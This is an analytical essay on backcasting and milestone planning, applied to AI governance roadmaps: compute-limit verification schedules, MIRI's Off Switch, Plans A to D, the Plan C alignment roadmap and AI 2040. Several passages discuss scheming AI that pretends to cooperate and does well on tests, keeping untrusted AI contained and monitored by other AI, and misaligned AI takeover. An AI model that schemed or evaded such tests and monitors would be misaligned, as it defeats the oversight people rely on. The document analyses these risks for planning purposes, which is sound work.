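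If the program lists actions that wouldn't work, it may miss a landmark, but it won't invent a false one. People are more likely to make the opposite mistake of overlooking a path, which makes a condition that the path would avoid look necessary. American energy planners did this in the early 1970s when their forecasts left out conservation.

Planners can draw the result as a tree:

- The limit is in force on 1 January 2034. *All of these:*
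  - The checks work. *All of these:*
    - Checking equipment is running in every large data centre.
    - Trained inspectors are at work.
  - States have agreed to the limit. *Any of these:*
    - A treaty among many states. *All of these:*
      - Negotiators agree on a text.
      - Enough states ratify it.
      - Each state can enforce the limit on its own developers.
    - A deal between the states that own most of the chips. *All of these:*
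      - Their leaders agree on terms.
      - Each state can enforce the limit on its own developers.

A milestone is necessary if every branch between it and the top is an "all of these". If at least one of those branches is an "any of these", the milestone is path-specific, unless it appears under every alternative, as enforcement does here.

If a necessary milestone is impossible, so is the end state. *Landmark-Based Plan Recognition* (2016) applies this to programs that try to infer someone's goal from their actions. These programs can discard a candidate goal when some of its landmarks, or necessary milestones, are out of reach.

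Even a complete list of necessary milestones doesn't show that a path exists. If no plan can reach the goal, then "every valid plan passes through X" is true for any X, because there are no valid plans to make it false. Planners could therefore derive a sensible-looking list of milestones for an impossible goal and see nothing wrong with it. Trying to find every necessary milestone isn't a shortcut either. *The More the Merrier* (2020) cites a proof by Hoffmann and colleagues that finding and ordering them all is in the same class of difficulty as deciding whether any plan exists, so most programs look for only some of them.

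### Start dates and the critical path

Suppose the government chooses the treaty. Its planners now need to know when each task has to begin.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that developers first build and pilot the checking equipment, then world-class experts try to defeat it, and then factories produce it. The experts might come from intelligence agencies or enter an international competition. The testing has to be rigorous because a government that wanted to cheat could enlist its chip designers, manufacturers and cloud companies.

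The durations below are invented, though the four engineering tasks before the trial add up to the five years that Harack and colleagues estimated.

| Task | Invented duration (months) | What has to finish first | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop and pilot the equipment | 24 | Nothing | 1 January 2028 |
| Test it against attack | 12 | Development | 1 January 2030 |
| Manufacture it | 12 | Attack tests | 1 January 2031 |
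| Install it | 12 | Manufacture, legislation | 1 January 2032 |
| Negotiate the treaty | 24 | Nothing | 1 July 2028 |
| Pass national legislation | 12 | Negotiation | 1 July 2030 |
| Recruit and train inspectors | 18 | Legislation | 1 July 2031 |
| Run a trial | 12 | Installation, training | 1 January 2033 |

The planners calculate the last column from the bottom up. The trial takes a year, so it must start by 1 January 2033, and installation and training both have to finish by then. When several tasks are waiting for the same one, the earliest deadline counts. Installation needs the legislation by January 2032, but recruitment needs it by July 2031, so legislatures have to finish by July 2031. In general,

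$$LS_i = \min_j LS_j - d_i,$$

where \(LS_i\) is the latest start of task \(i\), \(d_i\) is its duration, and \(j\) runs over the tasks that can't begin until \(i\) is complete.

The *critical path* is the longest chain of tasks that have to follow one another. Here it is the engineering chain, from development to the trial:

$$24 + 12 + 12 + 12 + 12 = 72 \text{ months}.$$

The political chain, from negotiation through training to the trial, takes five and a half years. The eight tasks would take ten and a half years if done one at a time, but they take six in parallel.

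A delay on the critical path delays the limit, but other work may have time to spare. If all the work that can start on 1 January 2027 does so, the engineers have a year to spare and the negotiators 18 months, so faster negotiations wouldn't bring the limit forward.

Some of these constraints are softer than others. Equipment has to exist before it can be tested, but a factory can start production before the tests are over. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends testing first because this uses organisations' limited time efficiently. A government in a hurry could test and produce at the same time, and risk having to scrap what it had made. This would shorten the engineering chain by a year but bring the limit forward by only six months, because the political chain would then be the longest.

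Even so, much of the work needs what Scher calls serial time, because its steps can't overlap. Scher warns that states may not have this time if they begin only when the danger is acute, for example after a catastrophe. On the invented figures, a government that began after a disaster in July 2030 would have its limit in July 2036. Money might shorten some of the tasks, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that most of the specific technical problems were receiving little or no work in early 2025. Funders had granted $4.1 million in 2024 for one family of hardware guarantees, and expected to add $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms more broadly.

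### Adding probabilities

The schedule shows when each task has to start, but not how likely it is to succeed. To keep the arithmetic short, the planners could group the eight tasks into five milestones:

1. the equipment works in a pilot;
2. it survives the attack tests;
3. factories have made enough of it;
4. the treaty is in national law, and inspectors are ready;
5. installation and the trial succeed.

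If each of the five milestones on the treaty path has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the path has about a 33% chance of success. Running the negotiations alongside the engineering saves time but doesn't improve these odds, because both still have to succeed.

The estimated chance of success also depends on how the planners divide up the work. If they split the same plan into ten steps and gave each an 80% chance, they would get 11%, even though the plan would be no riskier than before. Smaller steps should usually have higher probabilities. If a planner uses 80% for every step, the result mostly reflects the number of steps.

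A second path helps. Suppose the deal between the chip-owning states has a 20% chance, and the two paths are *independent*, meaning that the failure of one tells the planners nothing about the other. The government fails only if both fail, so its chance of success is

$$1 - (1 - 0.33)(1 - 0.20) \approx 0.46.$$

But these paths are not independent. Both need the same equipment, so both fail if it doesn't work. The chance that the first three milestones hold is \(0.8^3 \approx 0.51\). Once the equipment exists, the treaty path has a \(0.8^2 = 0.64\) chance of success. The deal's overall chance of 20% becomes \(0.20 / 0.51 \approx 0.39\). If nothing else links the two paths, the government's chance is

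$$0.51 \times \bigl[1 - (1 - 0.64)(1 - 0.39)\bigr] \approx 0.40.$$

The second path therefore adds about 7 percentage points, whereas an independent one would have added 13. It might add nothing, if the deal could succeed only in circumstances where the treaty would also succeed. If instead the deal succeeded whenever the equipment existed but the treaty failed, the total would be 51%, the chance that the equipment exists. This could happen if tension between the great powers ruined a broad treaty but frightened their leaders into a narrow deal. So planners looking for a backup should prefer a path that would survive whatever is most likely to ruin the first one, even if another backup is more likely to succeed on its own.

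The same arithmetic gives a reason to work on necessary milestones first. If extra money raised the chance of a working pilot from 80% to 95%, the government's overall chance would rise from 40% to 47%, because both paths would benefit. Spending the money to raise the chance of the treaty's own milestone by the same amount would increase the overall chance only to 44%.

None of this makes the 80% estimate more accurate. People who want a path to work may estimate every step too generously, and the path that looks best may just be the one with the most generous estimates.

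### What makes a milestone useful

A milestone helps planners only if they can tell when they have missed it and know what to do next. So it should be observable, have a date, and be assigned to someone. Missing it should also change what people expect.

Many milestones meet the first three conditions but not the last. "The foreign ministry hosts a conference on AI verification by June 2029" is observable, dated and assigned. But the limit would be about as likely if the ministry cancelled the conference, because negotiators can meet elsewhere. "The equipment has survived its attack tests by 1 January 2031" is much more informative. Those tests are on the critical path, so if they overrun, the government has to speed up a later task or give up the 2034 date.

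The milestone also has to come early enough for somebody to respond. A failed trial in December 2033 would be very informative but would leave no time to fix anything. The Dutch protein project had a clear, dated milestone of 5% of the meat market by 2005. By then the project and its successor had ended, so neither team was there to revise the plan when the market fell short.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) criticise four milestones that other researchers had proposed the year before: a classification of AI risks, research on how much AI adds to each risk, a classification of possible policies, and a blueprint that matches policies to different conditions in society. Casper and colleagues find the milestones easy to agree with but "unworkably vague", because it is unclear what would count as achieving them. The first had arguably been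 achieved before it was proposed, since the AI Risk Repository, a public database that classifies the risks discussed in the literature, already existed.

Because the milestone is vague, an official could declare the classification complete on the first day or insist for years that it needed more work. Casper and colleagues worry about the second possibility, since opponents of regulation could use unfinished research as a reason to delay it. It is easier to tell when a government has failed to meet their own list of 15 regulatory goals. They compared the list with policy in seven jurisdictions, including China, the European Union and the United States, and found substantial room for improvement in all seven.

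A stricter version of the first milestone might read, "By 30 June 2028, the government's testing body has published a list of AI risks and named, for each one, a test that would detect it." If the body misses the deadline because it can't find a test for some risks, the planners at least learn which research to fund.

### Checking the path forward

Working forward from the present can expose a dependency that nobody noticed when working backward. Suppose negotiations are scheduled to end in mid-2030, six months before the attack tests finish. Rival states would have to accept foreign equipment in their data centres before anyone had shown that it can't be used for spying, so they would probably refuse to settle the text until the tests were over.

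If the last six months of negotiation have to wait for the tests, there is a new longest chain, made up of development, tests, the end of the negotiations, legislation, training and the trial:

$$24 + 12 + 6 + 12 + 18 + 12 = 84 \text{ months}.$$

The latest start moves forward a year, to 1 January 2027, and manufacture is no longer on the critical path. The planners could recover six months by training inspectors before the legislation passes. Otherwise they have to shorten another step or postpone the limit.

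A forward check of this sort still assumes one future. *Combining backcasting and exploratory scenarios to develop robust water strategies* (van Vliet and Kok, 2013) describes a way to test a backcast against several. In ten water-planning studies in Europe and neighbouring countries, groups of about 15 to 20 people first wrote up to four exploratory scenarios for 2050. These included "Economy First", in which markets dominate, and "Fortress Europe", in which Europe closes its borders and neglects the environment. Each group then chose one end state, such as enough water for farming, and worked backward from it within each scenario, noting the obstacles and opportunities. The organisers called a strategy *robust* if it would work in every scenario.

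The scenarios affected the plans. Backcasts set in "Fortress Europe" averaged 11.7 obstacles, compared with 6.8 in "Policy Rules", where governments take the lead. Of about 130 strategies, the groups identified 59 as robust, including taxes and subsidies, monitoring, and wastewater treatment.

Some of these strategies are robust only in a loose sense. Three of the ten studies used all four scenarios, but the rest used fewer, and a strategy is more likely to work in two scenarios than in four. Two studies did just one backcast each, partly for lack of time and partly because participants wanted to work only in the sustainable future they liked. The strategies that recurred across studies also tended to be very general. Participants judged what would work without models to check their judgments, so van Vliet and Kok recommend calculating the effects afterwards.

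At Lake Peipsi in Estonia, participants could not find a way to bring phosphorus below their target of 0.04 milligrams per litre. This doesn't prove that the target was unattainable, but people who try and fail to find a path to a goal learn something about that goal.

Participants also argued about whether something like wastewater treatment was a milestone or an action, and van Vliet and Kok suggest dropping the distinction to save time. That may be sensible in a workshop, but a plan still needs the distinction, because a town can complete the action of building a treatment plant without reaching the milestone of a cleaner lake.

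### Plans with triggers

A backcast with a single schedule goes out of date as soon as something takes longer than expected. Dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a method described by Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), builds possible changes into the plan. For each action, planners estimate a *sell-by date*, after which it will no longer meet the target. They choose *signposts* to monitor, such as sea level or water demand, and set a *trigger*, the value of a signpost at which they will start a further action. The trigger has to be reached well before the sell-by date, because the new action takes time to prepare.

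Haasnoot and colleagues illustrate the method with the IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake that stores fresh water. Existing policy looked sufficient for about 30 years. Raising the lake by 10 centimetres would be enough until the 2050s, and raising it by 1.1 metres would last beyond 2100. But the largest change is also the most expensive and might never be needed, so they suggest first using water more efficiently and restricting building outside the dikes, so that the lake can still be raised later. The dates depend heavily on how often the Dutch will accept a water shortage. The 30-year estimate assumes a shortage once in 100 years. If they accept one every 10 years, existing policy may last about 50 years.

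London's flood plan shows how the dates can move. The original 2012 plan gave the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, until 2050 to decide what should succeed the Thames Barrier, the steel gates that protect the city from tidal surges. The successor has to be working by 2070, so the agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* brought the deadline forward to 2040 to leave enough time for planning and approval before construction. For the flood defences downstream, the agency raised its allowance for planning from 5 years to between 10 and 15. It checks its signposts every five years and revises the plan every ten, according to its guide *Taking an adaptive approach*.

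Then in August 2026 officials told the *Financial Times* that London would need the replacement between 2050 and 2060, at a cost of at least £20 billion, according to the Institution of Engineering and Technology's *Thames Barrier may need £20bn replacement decades earlier than predicted*. Rosanes writes in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that the gates have closed more often than expected and are wearing out faster. The current plan allows 30 years from the decision to a working replacement, so a barrier needed by 2060 requires a decision by 2030, and one needed by 2050 required it by 2020. The agency had intended to reassess the options by 2030, but it may now have to choose one by then or find a way to build much faster.

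The limit on training runs would need triggers too, since its threshold has to fall as algorithms improve. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the threshold starts at one-eighth of the compute needed to train a dangerous model, and that algorithms double in efficiency every year. The eightfold margin would halve each year and be gone after three. If states need a year to agree on a lower threshold, the trigger should be a twofold margin, which would be reached after two years.

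This works only if the signpost moves slowly enough. Haasnoot and colleagues note that gradual changes such as sea-level rise are easier to detect than changes in extreme floods, which vary widely from year to year anyway. If AI sped up research on algorithms so that efficiency doubled every three months, the margin would fall from 2 to 1 in three months, and the states would still have nine months of negotiation left.

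## AI governance and safety roadmaps built backward

Several groups have published roadmaps for getting through the arrival of superintelligence. Most start from an outcome they want and ask what would have to be in place first. They usually put events in order without dating them, and they set few milestones that have both a date and a test.

### A Narrow Path

*A Narrow Path* (2024) comes closest to a textbook backcast. Its authors assume that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and ask what response would solve the problem for at least 20 years without one country imposing it on the others. Their end state is transformative AI that stays under human control. They number their three phases from zero, but the logic is easier to see in reverse:

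- In Phase 2, "Flourishing", scientists learn to measure intelligence and to engineer AI that is safe by design. They need time for this.
- In Phase 1, "Stability", international institutions provide the time by keeping controls on AI from collapsing under rivalry between states.
- In Phase 0, "Safety", countries immediately pass laws and create institutions that stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Without these controls, Phase 1 would have nothing to protect.

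The plan depends most heavily on Phase 0 holding for 20 years. According to the paper, it should hold "with correct execution", but a sceptic would mainly want to know whether governments would execute it correctly.

A rough calculation shows how demanding 20 years could be. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, a list of further research to follow AI 2040, estimates how far a shortage of compute would slow an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. The best guess is that a tenfold cut in research compute would make it six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. Suppose the explosion would otherwise take one year, and that every further tenfold cut slows it by the same factor. To stretch it to 20 years, governments would have to cut research compute by a factor of

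$$10^{\log 20 / \log 6} \approx 47.$$

Over Larsen's interval, the answer ranges from about 28 to about 250. Governments could manage with a smaller cut if they also stopped the research itself, but research is harder to inspect than chips.

*The Direct Institutional Plan*, the campaign group ControlAI's follow-up to *A Narrow Path*, explains how to begin. Individual countries would adopt the measures at home, then build enough consensus and pressure for a treaty. Citizens can start by making the case to lawmakers, officials and journalists. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project proposes a similar order, with the United States regulating its own companies and then inviting China to match it. This approach is weakest between the two steps, when the first country bears the burden of regulation and its rivals don't.

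### MIRI's Off Switch and Halt

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, set out about 400 research questions for MIRI under four scenarios. They rate each scenario for four dangers, including "bad lock-in", such as a permanent global dictatorship:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world builds an Off Switch, then halts | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
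| The US government races for dominance | High | Low | High | High |
| Governments mostly leave companies alone | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| States threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The *Off Switch* is the technical, legal and institutional machinery for stopping dangerous AI development on demand. The *Halt* is a worldwide moratorium that uses it. Barnett and Scher propose first winning support for the Off Switch, then building it, pausing briefly and moving to a long moratorium, but they give no dates. The moratorium would end when the field has justified confidence that AI development can continue safely, which might take decades of research.

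The Off Switch is a good intermediate goal because a government could want it without believing that AI will escape human control. It would also help against terrorists, for example. Barnett and Scher's larger assumption is that governments will eventually have the political will to use it. They want the machinery ready by then, but working backward can't show that governments will make that decision.

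They are open about a related limit. Their diagram of how one scenario might lead to another assumes that the world avoids catastrophe at every step, so it leaves out the failures. The "Low" ratings in the first row should be read with this in mind. They describe a Halt that governments have actually achieved, and "difficult to implement" appears separately among its disadvantages. To compare plans, a reader also needs the chance of achieving each one and the risk if the attempt fails. Suppose a Halt has a 20% chance of adoption and a 5% risk of catastrophe once adopted, and that a failed attempt leaves a 50% risk. The overall risk is

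$$0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.41.$$

A much worse plan, with a 30% risk but a 60% chance of adoption, does slightly better, with an overall risk of 38%. These numbers are invented, and the Halt would do better with different ones.

*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* praises MIRI's agenda as the broadest plan anyone has published. It criticizes other plans for needing too many things to go right, and identifies eight conditions that must all hold for Google's approach to safety to work. MIRI's agenda is less fragile in this respect because it includes questions about how to get from each of the other three scenarios to an Off Switch.

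MIRI later turned the preferred scenario into a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances until development can proceed without catastrophic risk, while leaving people free to use today's safe applications. Someone would have to decide when that condition was met, and a state that expected to gain from resuming might judge the evidence differently from one that expected to lose.

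The case for the treaty rests on MIRI's belief that developers won't solve alignment before they build superintelligence. People who prefer to keep building under limits answer that a lot can go wrong in a 30-year halt, since countries may pull out, and that more capable AI could do much of the alignment research. The disagreement depends mainly on whether an AI can be good enough to do the hard parts of this research and still weak enough for people to control. Halting too early would give up the best research help available if such an AI is possible, but delaying the halt to get that help would lead to disaster if it isn't.

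### Superintelligence Strategy

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues expect that states will threaten to sabotage any rival that seems close to dominating the world with AI. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and want to make it stable. They also advise states to make AI chips at home in case supplies from Taiwan fail, and to adopt AI widely because they expect national strength to depend on it.

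The result is more a set of conditions than a chain of milestones. Barnett and Scher point out that such a standoff is stable only if states can see and damage each other's projects. Both are probably easy now, because training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips. That could change, in which case the strategy's main assumption would fail.

Security is awkward for the same reason. It has to be strong enough to keep powerful models away from terrorists, but weak enough for rival states to spy on the projects and disrupt them. A milestone such as "By 2029, no foreign state can interfere with our data centres" would be sensible on most other roadmaps, but reaching it during a sabotage standoff could start a war.

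### Plans A to D

All of these roadmaps need governments to act. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of AI 2040, sorts plans by the political will to reduce the risk and the lead time available. The resulting plans, labeled A to D, mostly correspond to situations people might find themselves in, so nobody can just pick the best one. The milestones in the last column of the table below are illustrations.

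| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time available | An example of a milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Several governments, including the American and Chinese ones | Years, often about a decade | Each country can check that the others are keeping the deal |
| B | The US government, without a deal | The American lead, plus whatever the government can add to it | Foreign rivals can no longer steal the leading models |
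| C | The leading company | 1 to 12 months | The company has fixed the conditions under which it will pause |
| D | A safety team in a company that won't slow down | Almost none | The team has safeguards cheap enough for the company to accept |

All four rows could share the same end state, in which nobody builds a misaligned superintelligence. The milestones still differ, because a milestone is useful only if somebody on the path can reach it in time. The five years of work on checking equipment for the 2034 limit are reasonable under Plan A but useless to a company with a six-month lead. A written promise to pause is essential under Plan C but matters much less if inspectors are already enforcing a treaty. All four lists should include a reliable way to tell whether a powerful AI is aligned.

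AI Futures Project adds Plan S, an indefinite halt. Larsen says its variants differ in what would end the halt, such as progress in alignment or ways of making people more intelligent. MIRI's Halt is a plan of this kind. Larsen also complains that nobody has worked out the rival plans as scenarios in nearly as much depth as Plan A, so they may contain unnoticed difficulties.

Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, sorts the lettered plans into two groups. Plan A and similar plans need public awareness, informed politicians and verification technology. Plan C and similar plans need companies that take alignment seriously to be as far ahead as possible, to have good alignment teams, and to use their lead when the time comes. Alexander wants people to work as hard as they can for a global pause and keep Plan C as a backup. But the two sets of preparations can conflict. For example, an employee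 who resigns in protest may raise awareness but also weaken the company's alignment team.

### The alignment roadmap for Plan C

The alignment roadmap that AI Futures Project published with AI 2040 is mainly for a world in which governments never agree to Plan A. Greenblatt and Larsen, who call it a very rough draft, imagine a responsible company that leads its competitors by 1 to 12 months. They set no dates. Their phases begin and end when AI reaches certain levels of ability, much like the triggers in Dutch water planning:

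1. *Preparation* lasts until AI speeds up the labour of AI research about threefold.
2. *Mitigation and elicitation* begins when AI can do a lot of useful safety research but may also be *scheming*, which means pretending to cooperate while pursuing other aims. The company tries to reduce that danger and get as much good research as it can.
3. *The pause* begins when the company stops making its AI more capable in general. It spends most of its lead on alignment.
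4. *After the handoff*, AI systems develop their own successors and make the strategic decisions.

By default, the company pauses when its AI is capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research, if people could trust it to. Pausing later makes each month of the pause more productive, since better AI does more research. But the company should pause earlier if it has an unusually large lead, or if it can't control untrusted AI for that long. It might also slow down early if its security is so bad that Chinese developers are mostly copying its models, because they would then slow down too and the company would lose little by being cautious.

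The company then has to decide whether to hand off. It would test how its AI behaves, improve it, and test it again on tasks the AI hadn't trained on. But a scheming AI would try to do well on the tests. Greenblatt and Larsen's main hope is to study scheming in AI systems built or chosen to resemble the dangerous ones, and to find remedies that work on both. The roadmap depends more on the assumption that these remedies will carry over than on any other, and it's hard to check before the handoff.

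If alignment looks too difficult, the company has other options, but they are hard to fit into 12 months. The company could try to emulate human brains on computers, which might take three to five years even with powerful AI and an enormous budget. It could also stop, let competitors overtake it, and give them whatever its safety researchers discover. Greenblatt and Larsen think a chief executive would be very unlikely to accept this, although people may later see it as obviously right.

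The end state leaves open who would be in charge. After the handoff, the AI systems might share an inexpensive alignment method with competitors, outpace them, get governments to restrict them, or sabotage them. Sabotage could include the company taking over the world. Avoiding misaligned superintelligence therefore doesn't determine whose values would shape the future, and a planner who cared about democracy would need to add further conditions.

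Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap is advice on how to use a small amount of time well, and they don't claim it shows that the goal is attainable. They think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely result of following the plan, and they expect companies to do something less reasonable in practice. The advice could be excellent even if the plan usually fails.

### Would anyone have a lead to spend?

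*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that Anthropic is in effect following something like Plan C, but will probably have less than a month of lead when it needs it. If AI made safety research ten times as fast, using a six-month lead to pause would equal five years of ordinary research, while a one-month lead would equal only ten months.

Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that Plan C is the same as racing in practice. Both a cautious company and a domineering one, he argues, would build powerful AI as fast as possible because they consider themselves the good guys. He is right about the period before the pause, when outsiders can't distinguish a company that will stop from one that only says it will. A useful milestone for Plan C would therefore come early and be hard to fake. For example, the company could publish the exact test result at which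 it will pause and give an outside body the right to announce when its AI has reached that result.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a plan that falls between the two groups. One company would stop training more capable models, move its staff to alignment and products, and ask other companies to join. If none did, it would resume training. The company would sacrifice less than if it stopped for good, and it would test whether competitors are willing to pause instead of assuming that they aren't. But Irving concedes that the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence. For example, a competitor might announce a pause but quietly continue small experiments, leaving it unclear whether it had joined.

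### Nearcasting

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, uses a method called *nearcasting*. Planners assume that transformative AI arrives soon, in a world much like the present one, and ask what people should do. They work out how good an outcome they can get under those conditions, rather than choosing the outcome first as backcasters do.

In 2023 Karnofsky described a playbook of interventions instead of a full plan. It included standards and monitoring, information security, and AI developers that are both successful and careful. A small improvement in any of these would help somewhat, and a large one might be enough even if the others went badly, so the playbook avoids the problem of needing eight conditions to all hold. Karnofsky thought this was about as much of a plan as people needed for now.

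The Plan C roadmap is much like a nearcast, since it takes the company's lead and the absence of a treaty as given. *Planning for extreme AI risks*, an earlier plan for a single responsible developer it calls Magma, is also much like one. Its author is dissatisfied both with plans that describe what the world would do if everyone were competent and with plans so practical that they dismiss international governance, which may turn out to be essential.

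Practical roadmaps tend to miss whatever takes a long time to prepare. A nearcaster in 2027 who assumed that superintelligence would arrive in 2029 would leave out the equipment for checking the 2034 limit, since it couldn't be ready in time. If every funder reasoned this way and superintelligence took until 2035, governments might want a limit and have no way to check it. The conditions a nearcaster assumes also go out of date. In 2023, Karnofsky could reasonably treat outside evaluators working inside AI companies as a distant prospect, but a nearcaster in December 2026 has to treat them as part of the present.

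Backcasters are more likely to overlook the people who would have to act. Working back from a Halt shows that governments must agree to build an Off Switch, but it doesn't identify a minister who would propose one next year. Backcasting can also make modest improvements look worthless because they don't lead to the chosen end state, even though they would help if the world never came close to it.

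### The roadmaps and the events of 2026

The roadmaps can be checked against developments in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (2026). *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. These are proper milestones because they have a date and somebody responsible. The order is odd, though, because minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

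*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the publication Transformer, describes three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. None of them is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, while Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

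Outside evaluators already work inside AI companies, though no law requires it. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access much like that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The four organisations can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The essay *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), by someone who works at METR, describes METR's job as building a prototype of the transparency that "Plan A- or B+" would need.

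| What the roadmaps need | Position on 5 December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A working trial of outside evaluation (Plans A and B) | METR works inside Anthropic and can publish without its consent | Met |
| Outsiders can see what every leading developer is doing (Off Switch, Plan A) | Embedded evaluators at two companies, with redactions, and auditors promised at six | Partly met |
| A government can stop dangerous development (Off Switch, A Narrow Path) | Three proposals in Congress | Untouched in law |
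| Rival states can check each other's chips (Off Switch, Plan A) | None of the three developments deals with this | Untouched |
| International institutions keep controls in place (A Narrow Path) | None of the three developments creates any | Untouched |
| The leading company is bound to spend its lead on alignment (Plan C) | The reported commitments cover safety teams and auditors, not a pause | Untouched |

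The first row is the easiest for companies to accept, and they can withdraw the access whenever they like. The untouched rows are those that would require companies or their governments to give up a competitive advantage. So the events are consistent with steady progress towards Plan A, but also with a world that goes no further than Plan C.

METR's work helps locate the present on the Plan C roadmap. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. The roadmap's first phase ends when AI speeds up research labour, rather than progress, threefold. Progress also depends on compute, so a doubling of progress could correspond to a larger increase in labour. Anthropic may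 therefore be near the end of the first phase or already past it. Outsiders can't easily tell, because the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it on 1 January 2027, they would not begin until July 2028. In July 2026, AI Futures Project expected companies to build AI smarter than people in one to ten years. If the one-year estimate is right, the evaluators that the act would send into the companies would arrive about a year too late.

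## AI 2040: Plan A, a detailed backcast and its critics

AI Futures Project published AI 2040 in July 2026. In the scenario, companies would have built superintelligence in 2030 if governments had not stepped in. The United States and China make their deal in 2029, only a year earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the group, told Lawfare that 2030 was the median estimate of Thomas Larsen, the project's lead, and that he himself expected superintelligence sooner.

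The story is told forward in time, but the plan behind it is a backcast. In its end state, people have given AI systems they trust the final say over some dangerous decisions. Before they can trust the systems, they need to solve alignment. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that human researchers alone probably couldn't do this in a decade. So they need help from AI about as capable as the best human experts, and they need to stop making AI more capable for several years while it does the research. No company or country will stop while its rivals carry on, so the leading countries need a deal and, because they don't trust each other, a way to check that the others are complying.

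Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the scenario's American government makes only good choices because the authors decided it would. Other countries have to follow their own interests, even if that means cheating.

| Step | What the authors stipulate | What they predict |
|---|---|---|
| Deal, 2029 | An American president proposes it and can carry it out | China accepts |
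| Declared and inspected chips | The United States opens its data centres to Chinese inspectors | Inspectors can account for about 98.5% of existing chips |
| Public research | American companies have to publish their methods | Companies elsewhere catch up |
| Pause, mid-2030s | The United States stops raising the limit on AI's abilities | People keep the AI contained, and economies grow enormously |
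| Handover, 2040 | The American government gives up some of its powers | Researchers have solved alignment by then |

### From the deal to the handover

Little of importance happens before the deal. Congress passes a modest transparency law in 2027, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the unnamed winner adopts Plan A. China agrees because it shares many of America's fears and because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

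The two governments then take control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move them all to data centres that the other side can inspect. Alexander thinks the supply is easy to control because only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide, and inspectors should be able to find most of the others through sales records.

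The checking equipment would be fairly cheap. Rodriguez and Cox put the initial cost at a few billion dollars, plus perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. It's less clear that it would be ready in time. Alexander expects it to take one to two years, but Harack and colleagues estimated five. Five years from the scenario's publication is July 2031, by which time companies would otherwise have built superintelligence. Friedman adds, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, that the project's own assessment lists core work on inspections as not started or not on track.

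Each country also makes itself vulnerable to the other. The United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips work only while China keeps sending them encrypted permission. China's data centres are in Canada on the same terms. If either country breaks the deal, the other can destroy its computing power. "AI 2040: Plan A" calls this arrangement *mutually assured compute destruction*.

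The 1.5% of chips that inspectors can't find could supply a secret project. AI Futures Project gives such a project less than a 10% chance of victory in this scenario and concludes that it wouldn't be worth attempting. One reader replied that slowing America could be a goal in itself. In that case, China might gain by signing and cheating even if its secret project failed.

Under the deal, AI companies publish how they train their models and what they do on their research computers, though conversations with customers are supposed to stay private. The authors predict that dozens of companies around the world would then catch up, so that no single company or government would control the best AI. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review, gives this prediction a roughly 70% chance of being right. Companies would also have less reason to invent new training methods, since they would have to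 give them away. The authors count this as an advantage, because people can switch off chips but can't un-invent a method.

In the early 2030s the two governments raise the permitted level of AI ability together, and in the mid-2030s they stop near the level of top human experts. They don't rely on this AI being aligned, so they keep it in guarded data centres, with network connections so slow that copying it out would take decades, and have AI from other companies and countries monitor it.

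Even so, *AI 2040: Plan A* predicts enormous economic changes during the pause. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and the rest live largely on a "citizen's dividend", which rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, finds the economic forecasts too optimistic but thinks the plan would survive much slower growth.

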